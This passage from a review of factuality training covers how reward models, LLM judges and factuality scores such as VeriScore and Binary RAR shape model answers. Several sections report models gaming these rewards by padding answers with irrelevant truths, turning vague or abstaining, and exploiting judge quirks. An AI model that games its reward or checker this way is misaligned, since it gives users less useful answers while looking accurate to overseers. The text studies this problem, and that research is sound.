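The check probably missed most of the answers it was meant to catch. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers that already had correct labels. If "positive" in their results means ineligible, as the small number of disqualifications suggests, the best judge missed 63% of the ineligible answers and the worst missed 81%. The check required all three judges to agree, so it would have missed at least as many as the worst judge did. The researchers wanted to remove only the poorest answers, to keep the benchmark mainly a measure of grounding, but many vague answers may have kept their scores.

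The judges also worked better when they were given the request and the answer but not the document. Without the document, however, a judge can detect that an answer gives no reasons for a fall in revenue, but not whether it left out the most important reason.

Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues describe, keeps the check but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They also judge whether every claim in the answer is consistent with the document, and a single unsupported claim means the whole answer is scored as inaccurate.

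Under these rules, answers A and C would both fail because of A's three errors. B would also fail if the judges considered it too vague; otherwise it would get full marks. An eligibility check can therefore stop B from winning, but it can't give A credit for being more useful.

### Specific details that nobody needs

Scores that give credit for information can encourage a different kind of padding. "Tarrow's school in Perth had 61 windows" rules out many possibilities and is much more surprising than "Tarrow was a botanist", so a score based on specificity or surprise would give it more credit. Yet hardly anyone who asks about Tarrow wants to know it. The claim may also pass the fact-check if the number appears in an old building survey.

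Lin and colleagues' definition of informativeness avoids this problem because it concerns the uncertainty that the question raises. A reader who wants to know why Tarrow matters learns nothing from the number of windows, but someone restoring the school could need exactly that. Lists of expected facts can reflect the same difference if the people or programs writing them have information about what the reader wants.

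Even on the right topic, a less specific answer is sometimes more useful. GRANOLA QA gives "Westcliff-on-Sea" full marks and "Essex" a lower score, but a reader who has never heard of Westcliff-on-Sea may learn more from "Essex", and a reader in another country may learn more from "England".

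## What models learn when trained on factuality scores

If safe, general claims score higher on precision, a model trained to raise its precision should learn to make more of them. Several research groups have trained models this way. The models usually became more accurate, but some also wrote shorter, vaguer or less relevant answers, depending on what else the reward included.

### Learning from pairs of answers

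Early experiments used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used this method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). For biographies, they had a model write ten answers about each of 296 people, which gave 45 possible pairs per person. In each pair, the answer with the higher factuality score counted as the better one. *FLAME* (2024) describes the same procedure, with FActScore ranking the ten biographies and tied pairs left out.

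A pair records which answer scored higher, but not how much information either answer contains. If answers A and B about Agnes Tarrow formed a pair, the model would learn to imitate B. Tian and colleagues therefore reported the numbers of correct and incorrect facts as well as the percentage correct. With both counts, a reader can tell whether a model added correct facts or only removed wrong ones.

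Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that training for precision in many earlier studies led to shorter, less detailed answers. They explain that more precise answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. A model trained with DPO can then learn to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones.

### Meta's three-part reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, released their study in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography (FActScore's 183 people), and the hardest parts of Factory and FactBench. They used VeriScore to count supported claims. They also had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The *win rate* is how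 often GPT-4o preferred the trained model, so a rate below 50% means it judged the answers worse overall.

First, they had the original model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, so the model had learned to make fewer mistakes partly by saying less.

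Next, they tried DPO, pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10% so that the model wouldn't learn to be brief. With this control, precision rose to 67.8% and the number of supported claims recovered to 25.7, but the answers did not stay useful, with a win rate of only 37.8%.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote four new answers to each question, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which was too slow for this training, so the researchers rewrote it to take under five seconds.

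For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second part gives credit for detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. The third part is a fixed bonus if a language model picks the answer over one the original model generated. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the third. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

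An early experiment showed why they wanted the bonus. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and offered "more information on immigration law". It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes, which made it a more natural version of the padding in answer C.

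### What each part of the reward did

The researchers then trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
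| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. A developer who looked only at the first two measures would choose it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined its answers and found that it had inflated both measures with general, correct statements that were less relevant to the question.

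Rewarding detail probably also raised precision, because adding safe, general claims increases both the detail score and precision. The two parts of the reward therefore encouraged the same padding.

The relevance bonus fixed most of the problem with little loss of precision or detail. Compared with training on precision alone, it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 percentage points and answers averaged one fewer supported claim. The researchers chose this version as their main model, so the main model was trained without an explicit reward for detail. Its win rate ranged from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on Factory, where GPT-4o still picked the original model's answers slightly more often.

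In the table, the model trained on precision alone makes more supported claims than the original, 30.0 against 23.5. Its answers got worse because the facts were less relevant. These results differ from the paper's introduction, which says that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. An answer with one correct claim and no errors scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with fifty scores 0.98. An answer without errors can therefore always raise its score by adding another safe claim, but ordinary precision wouldn't reward the addition. Training on ordinary precision might well have produced the shorter answers that the introduction describes.

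The table below shows the reward for each of the three Tarrow answers, assuming the judge prefers only answer A to the reference answer.

| Answer | Precision part only | With relevance (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: specific, with three errors | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| B: vague on every point | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| C: answer A plus ten obvious truths | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.10 |

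B scores highest in every column. Without credit for detail, A would overtake it only if the relevance bonus were worth more than 0.27. The bonus probably works in training because it is used to compare four of the model's own answers to one question, which are more alike than A and B. Their precision may differ by only a few percentage points, so a bonus of 0.1 can decide which one scores highest. If the model started to write answers like B, the bonus would be too small to discourage them.

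The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked the answers by hand. They also trained and tested the models with versions of VeriScore, so the models may have learned some of its quirks. They tried to limit this risk by using different language models inside the scorer for training and testing.

### Rewarding an answer only if it contains no errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler reward called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction between them and 0 otherwise. Under the checker's instructions, leaving information out is not an error, and a claim that doesn't appear in the pages is acceptable.

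Under Binary RAR, Tarrow answer A gets 0 because the sources contradict three of its claims. C also gets 0, because adding obvious truths doesn't remove the errors, so padding doesn't raise the score. But B gets 1, and so would answer D, whose nine sentences about Tarrow's "quiet passion" are too vague for any source to contradict.

Training also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the trained model $\pi$ should maximise

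$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The *KL divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs.

The researchers trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real users' questions. For comparison, they also trained both with a VeriScore reward, which appears to have been just the share of supported claims, without Meta's relevance bonus. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The *hallucination rate* is the percentage of claims that the checker found no support for.

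| Measure | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucination | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| General answer quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper gives two figures for the original model's hallucination rate on long answers. The 76.2% in the introduction covers only biographies, while the 61.9% in the main results is an average that also includes WildHallucination, a set of questions about people, places, computing and other subjects. The 39.3% reduction in the abstract refers to this average.

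Binary RAR's advantage in accuracy on WildHallucination was only 0.3 percentage points, but its advantage in general quality was bigger. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers to ordinary requests, with a correction for length. Training with the VeriScore reward cut the model's AlpacaEval score by more than a fifth. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that this model learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to make high-level, trivially true statements. Since the VeriScore reward seems to have lacked a relevance bonus, the comparison doesn't show that Binary RAR beats Meta's full reward. Meta's win rate also fell below 50% when precision was the only reward.

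The change in the number of claims is more encouraging. After training with Binary RAR, the average biography had 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had therefore removed about 16 wrong claims per biography and almost no correct ones. (These counts imply that about 71% of claims were wrong before training and 37% after, less than the published 76.2% and 45.8%. The published rates probably average each biography's own percentage, so a short biography counts as much as a long one.)

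The model also learned to answer short questions with "I don't know", since an abstention contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, it declined to answer 55.2%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers instructed it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, about the same as before training, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

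### Why the model didn't become completely vague

A model could earn the maximum reward by answering every question like B. The drift penalty is the main reason it doesn't. For the objective above, the ideal trained model has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

All answers without contradictions get a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If the original model was nine times as likely to write one correct answer as another, the ideal trained model still is. The reward does not favor vague correct answers over specific ones.

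Vague answers can still become more common, because a larger share of them are correct. Suppose the original model gives a specific answer 90% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time, and the vague ones never contain contradictions. The table shows what happens if training removes every answer with a contradiction.

| Subject | Specific answers without contradictions | Vague answers before training | Vague answers after training |
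|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 80% | 10% | 12% |
| Obscure | 10% | 10% | 53% |

Roughly speaking, a reader should want a model to stay specific about subjects it knows well and become vague about those it doesn't. Training doesn't fully achieve this in practice, and the result depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different values, a $\beta$ of 0.001 led the model to write brief, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. They used 0.003 for the main 4B model but 0.001 for the 8B one, so a value that is safe for one model may be too low for another.

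They also planned to stop training if a model's score on any general test fell by more than 10%. A model that gave empty answers to everything would probably have triggered this rule. The good results therefore depend on the penalty and the monitoring of general quality as well as the reward.

Changing the reward while keeping the penalty made the model worse. One version rewarded the percentage of claims that the sources didn't contradict, and the model added correct but less relevant statements. This makes sense because adding correct statements raises a percentage but can't change a score of 0 to 1. Another version had the checker rate factuality from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the checker scored higher.

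The number of correct claims can't show whether the model became somewhat vaguer, because a vague claim counts as much as a specific one. The steady AlpacaEval score makes a large loss of detail less likely, and in the published examples the Binary RAR model gives more detail than the VeriScore model. But the researchers chose those examples, and a few missing dates might not affect a judge's comparison of general quality. A better test would compare each claim with the original model's claim on the same point.

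### A second comparison of the two rewards

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with both rewards, this time including Meta's terms for detail and relevance. They used VeriScore's combined score, which credits both precision and the number of supported claims. The table gives averages over five sets of questions.

| Model | Original | Three-part reward | Binary RAR |
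|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards had almost the same effect, and the starting model mattered far more. Llama gained about 6.5 points from either reward, while the two smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Binary RAR results. A model that removes most of its wrong claims and keeps its correct ones should get a clearly higher combined score, but Luo and colleagues found that Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's score on biographies only from 39.9 to 40.1. The two studies used different checkers and may have differed in other parts of the training, so neither reward is certain to work equally well on another model.

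Luo and colleagues got larger gains with their own method. They used VeriScore to label each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer using only the reliable steps. Training on the labels and the rewritten answers raised Qwen3-8B's biography score to 49.7. The method also shortened the three Qwen models' final answers by 56% to 63%, though their combined scores rose.

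GPT-5 was instructed to "downweight, soften, or omit" unreliable information, especially dates, names and numbers. Softening a doubtful date may be honest, but it produces a coarse claim, which VeriScore counts as fully correct. The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors and how much from making them too vague to mark wrong.

### Rewarding answers that cover a checklist

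A reward can instead specify what an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Baidu, describes a method that builds a checklist of this content from the model's own answers. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and keeps the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant details. The checklist therefore contains true things the model can already say about the question.

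The reward has three main parts. *Checklist recall* is the share of all checklist items that the answer covers correctly. *Checklist precision* counts only the items the answer addresses, and is the share of those it gets right. *Truthfulness* is the average score that a small reward model gives to all the claims in the answer. This model learned from the claims checked earlier, so training needs no further searches. The answer also earns smaller rewards for general quality, format and length.

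The Baidu researchers varied the weights of the three main parts while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that need long answers. LongWiki recall uses a target of 32 supported claims.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
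| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

FActScore would rank the model trained only on truthfulness first, but on Factory a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 15.3% of the time. This model's recall fell by almost half on LongWiki. On LongFact and Factory its recall rose slightly, but its answers still lost most comparisons. Meta's researchers also found that rewarding precision alone produced more supported claims but worse answers.

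The combined reward raised both precision and recall on LongWiki. Its win rates look especially good partly because the original model was easy to beat, since it had no training in following instructions and relied on ten worked examples in its prompt.

Giving credit for detail lowered the win rate in Meta's experiment but raised it in the Baidu study, which used a different starting model. With FActScore alone as the reward, the Baidu model's win rate on LongFact was 29.6%. Adding credit for the number of claims raised it to 70.3%. The Baidu starting model gave much less complete answers on LongFact, so adding facts of any kind may have improved them. The judge may also have preferred longer answers.

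Whether a checklist discourages vagueness depends on how strictly the checker matches claims. Suppose the list contains the correct version of all ten points in answer A. If "born in the 19th century" doesn't count as covering "born in 1897", the three main parts of the combined reward give A about 0.70 and B 0.50. If the checker accepts the vaguer versions, B gets 1.00. Even under the strict rule, C scores higher than A, at about 0.78, because C's padding raises its average truthfulness score.

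A list drawn from the model's own answers also can't include anything the model doesn't know, so it doesn't encourage guessing. But the model gets no credit for an important fact that was missing from all eight answers.

### Checklists written by stronger models

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, write the checklists. A third model merged the two lists for each question into at most 25 points and marked some as required. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, only if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points.

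They compared this with an all-or-nothing reward for accuracy, which is stricter than Binary RAR because a single unsupported sentence makes the reward zero even if nothing contradicts it. On Qwen3-4B, this reward raised the share of answers with no unsupported sentences from 21.4% to 41.2%. Average checklist coverage fell from 45.9% to 33.4%, and the number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7.

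Most of that fall in coverage may have little to do with the reward. One of the four tests in the average, biographies written without source documents, accounts for about 70% of the fall. Coverage on that test dropped to around 4% with every reward, even the one based only on coverage. Without that test, the average fell from about 48% to 43%. The clearest loss was on FACTS Grounding, where coverage fell from about 60% to 43% and the number of factual sentences halved.

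Coverage fell more consistently with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, dropping from an average of 36.4% to either 16.3% or 22.3%. The paper's summary and detailed results seem to swap the figures for the all-or-nothing reward and one that adds credit for detail and relevance, but coverage fell sharply with both. In early runs, the model's answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers.

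Rewarding only the checklist caused the opposite problem. Qwen3-4B's coverage rose to 54.6% and its answers grew to 36 factual sentences, but fewer than 10% of the answers were free of unsupported sentences. The best compromise was a weighted sum:

$$0.5\times\text{no unsupported sentences}+0.4\times\text{checklist coverage}+0.1\times\text{relevance}$$

With this reward, 27.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers had no unsupported sentences and coverage was 49.9%, both higher than before training. Adding the reward's parts works better than multiplying them because an answer with one mistake still gets credit for what it covers.

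If the checklist requires the correct, specific version of all ten points in the Tarrow answers, and we ignore relevance, A without its errors would score 0.82. B would score 0.50 because it contains nothing false, and A and C as written would each score about 0.22. The padding in C adds nothing to its score. A model that knows the details scores higher by giving them than by being vague, but a model that is likely to get even one of them wrong may still score higher with B.

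Wang and colleagues used the same kind of checklist for training and for measuring coverage, so the model may have improved partly by learning to satisfy the checklist judge. Two other tests provide a partial check. On CL-bench, which has its own checklists, the combined reward raised Qwen3-4B's score from 12.6% to 13.6%, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 9.0%. In creative writing, a judge preferred the model's work to a fixed opponent's in 20.8% of comparisons before training, 29.2% after training with the combined reward, and 10.8% after training with the all-or-nothing reward.

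Models can also learn shortcuts unrelated to vagueness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models rewarded for staying faithful to source documents learn to copy sentences from them. A copied sentence is specific and fully supported, but it may not answer the question. The paper also reports that common defences shifted the problem without solving it.

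## How human raters and reward models judge vague answers

Developers also train most chatbots on preferences. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score new answers. If people prefer vague answers or reward models score them higher, this training could make a chatbot vaguer even when no factuality score is involved.

A common formula links the choices to the scores. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, then

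$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will pick each one half the time. With a lead of 1 point, the higher-scoring answer is predicted to win 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2 points, 88%. Accuracy and detail are not scored separately, so anything that sways the raters can affect the score.

### Pairs of answers that differ mainly in vagueness

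*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and people agree about vague answers, and did the same for length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. It defines vagueness as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. In its example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

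To test vagueness, the team used 100 questions about research on language processing, such as how researchers have studied programs that ask clarifying questions. People had written 78 for an earlier dataset, and the team generated the other 22. They chose scientific questions because these need detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault.

GPT-4o produced each pair in three steps:

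1. It answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer as a broad overview that touched on many aspects without explaining them.
3. It rewrote the overview to be more concrete, explaining the most relevant aspect in depth at about the same length.

The pair consists of the second and third texts. Both are rewrites, so a judge can't tell them apart by checking which one was rewritten.

Four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each chose the better answer in each pair. Three people also judged every pair, and their majority vote decided the human choice.

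Crowd workers did the rating for the other four features, but three of the researchers did it for vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The researchers knew what the study was about, which could have made them judge vague answers more harshly. The published agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on 56 pairs and split two to one on 42, with the remaining two pairs left out because of ties.

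### How often the vague answer won

The reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, much more often than the human judges did. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the models' preference could be slight. Their disagreement with people is clearer. They differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs, compared with an average of 39.4% over all five features, so their agreement with people on vagueness was no better than chance. The three chatbots also favoured vague answers more than people did, and they differed from people most on vagueness and length.

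These vague answers differ somewhat from answer B about Agnes Tarrow, which makes the same ten points as answer A but less precisely. GPT-4o's overviews cover more aspects of the subject than the specific answers do, so a judge that picks an overview may be choosing it for its breadth.

Formatting could also explain some of the preference for vague answers. In the only vagueness pair the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", and the specific answer is ordinary prose. In the separate test of list formatting, models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague answers had labelled points, the layout may have raised their reward model scores more than the vagueness did. Converting every answer to plain prose and scoring the pairs again would show how much the layout mattered.

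### Where the preference could come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models' training data. They labelled which answers in 2,500 pairs had each feature. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could easily learn from these choices that lists and jargon are signs of quality.

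Vagueness is harder to explain this way. Its correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the test pairs, where people usually preferred the specific answer. So the reward models don't seem to have learned to favor vague answers directly from the raters' choices. Across all five features, the average correlation with being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the models seem to rely on these features in ways that people don't.

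The researchers suggest that raters may have penalised vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. Their experiments don't test this conjecture. The reasoning resembles the argument about factual precision, with a human rater in place of the fact-checker.

If the conjecture is right, raters should turn against a specific answer only when they notice an error in it. A test could use three answers to each question: a specific and correct one, the same answer with one false detail, and a vague one. Half the raters would get reliable sources and time to check them. These raters should choose the vague answer more often than the other raters do when the specific answer contains the false detail, but not when it is correct. The experimenters could then train one reward model on each group's choices. If the model trained on the choices of raters with sources gave higher scores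 to vague answers in general, it would have learned to avoid the risk of specific claims from raters who were only penalizing errors.

### Retraining on counterexamples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to be vague, and kept the other as the preferred answer. Training on a thousand of these pairs taught the reward models to score vague answers lower.

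The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after the researchers retrained the models separately for each feature. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in disagreement.

| Feature | Preference for answers with the feature | Disagreement with people | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
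| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. That improvement came entirely from vagueness and jargon, since the changes in the other three features roughly cancel out. When the researchers retrained the models on vagueness, jargon and length together, their preference rate for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

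This is a large effect for a small amount of new data, but GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing from the same instructions, so the models may have learned to recognise its way of writing an overview. The training pairs also compare a better answer with a vague version of a worse one, so they never show a good answer losing only because it is vague. A stronger test would use vague answers written by people, or coarse ones like answer B.

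### Judges that fall for precise-looking details

Other experiments find the opposite fault. To build *JudgeBiasBench*, a set of tests for model judges, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, 2026) started with pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove specific details from the better answer and add some to the worse one, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 362 pairs. In their example, a wrong answer contains the claim that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90", where the extra digits make it look more careful but don't make it correct.

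The researchers made similar pairs for confidence, giving the worse answer the more assertive wording. The table shows how many of each judge's correct choices became wrong after the changes.

| Judge | Added details | Added confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.5% | 35.3% |
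| Auto-J-13B | 75.1% | 45.5% |

Some of these reversals are probably noise, because rewriting can also turn a wrong choice into a right one. Across the twelve kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much stronger evidence of bias.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Skywork model (the third in the table) also took part in the vagueness study. Details hardly affected Claude but misled the Skywork model nearly a fifth of the time, even though the four reward models in the vagueness study favoured vague answers on average. Both preferences could come from rewarding answers that look thorough, since a long list of general points and a scattering of exact figures can each give that impression. A judge could therefore prefer "Tarrow contributed to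 botany, education, exploration and publishing" in one comparison and "The guide described exactly 412 species" in another. Neither study tests this explanation.

*BiasScope* (2026) reports a similar preference for detail in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. As a judge, it tended to favour answers that seemed precise, even when the details were wrong. It also favoured specific advice over cautious guidance, even when caution was called for.

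### Confident answers and hedges

People also respond to tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive answers, and that an answer's assertiveness affected how they marked its errors. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. Raters can therefore judge a confident mistake more favorably than a fact-checker would.

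Hedges seem to have a smaller effect in ordinary preference data. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four public preference datasets and found hedges such as "I think" in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters didn't favour extra confidence. However, the chosen and rejected texts differed in many other ways, and people may hedge more in answers that are worse anyway.

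The human data showed only a small difference, but a reward model trained on it reacted much more strongly to phrasing. The researchers gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that people will choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

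Newer reward models have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

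They could largely correct this without retraining. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction $p$ that tracks hedging. They then removed that part of each answer's representation:

$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

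After the change, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers where they hadn't. This is close to what a developer would want, because hedging then helps an answer mainly when the judging model's knowledge is unreliable.

A reward model can penalise hedges and also favour vague claims. "Tarrow made a lasting contribution to Scottish botany" is vague but has no hedge, while "Tarrow may have graduated in 1919" is specific but hedged. A reward model with both faults would score the first sentence higher on both counts, and training on its scores could produce confident answers that say little.

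Hedges can still help readers if they appear where a system is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only where an AI system was wrong, and people's acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The system's own hedges worked less well, because only 69% of them fell on errors. When it hedged a correct answer, acceptance of that answer fell from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences were not statistically significant. Raters may be right to dislike misplaced hedges, but a reward model that learns to penalize all hedges also discourages the useful ones.

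### Telling raters to reward humility

Raters' instructions could have the opposite effect. In OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), one example question asks what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the size of the cannonball, and offered several outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

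They suspected that this over-hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of what one knows. Raters may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They based this suspicion on examples they had noticed, and didn't compare raters with and without the instruction. They called for more research on how instructions affect the data.

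Later measurements of related models suggest the opposite. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the one trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt, while the other two did the reverse. Both findings could be true, since a model may hedge on open questions about pumpkins and sound certain about capital cities. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat over-hedging as a general result of OpenAI's instructions.

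More precise instructions might avoid both problems. Under a scoring guide in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge checks whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and distinguishes an answer that identifies its doubtful points from one that expresses doubt without saying where. "I'm unsure whether she graduated in 1919 or 1921" should therefore score higher than "Some of this may be wrong." Hedging about the pumpkin should earn no credit if the outcome is clear. But a judge who can't tell which claims are correct would have to fall back on tone.

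### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward model for one fault can make a chatbot exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with length. They trained a small Llama model on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for long answers:

$$\text{reward}=\text{reward model's score}-\lambda\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

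A *token* is a word or part of a word. With $\lambda=4$, cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 saves 4 points.

The penalty made answers shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedges make answers longer. The reward model in this experiment was also one of the five that preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, so deleting a hedge could raise the score both by shortening the answer and by making it more direct.

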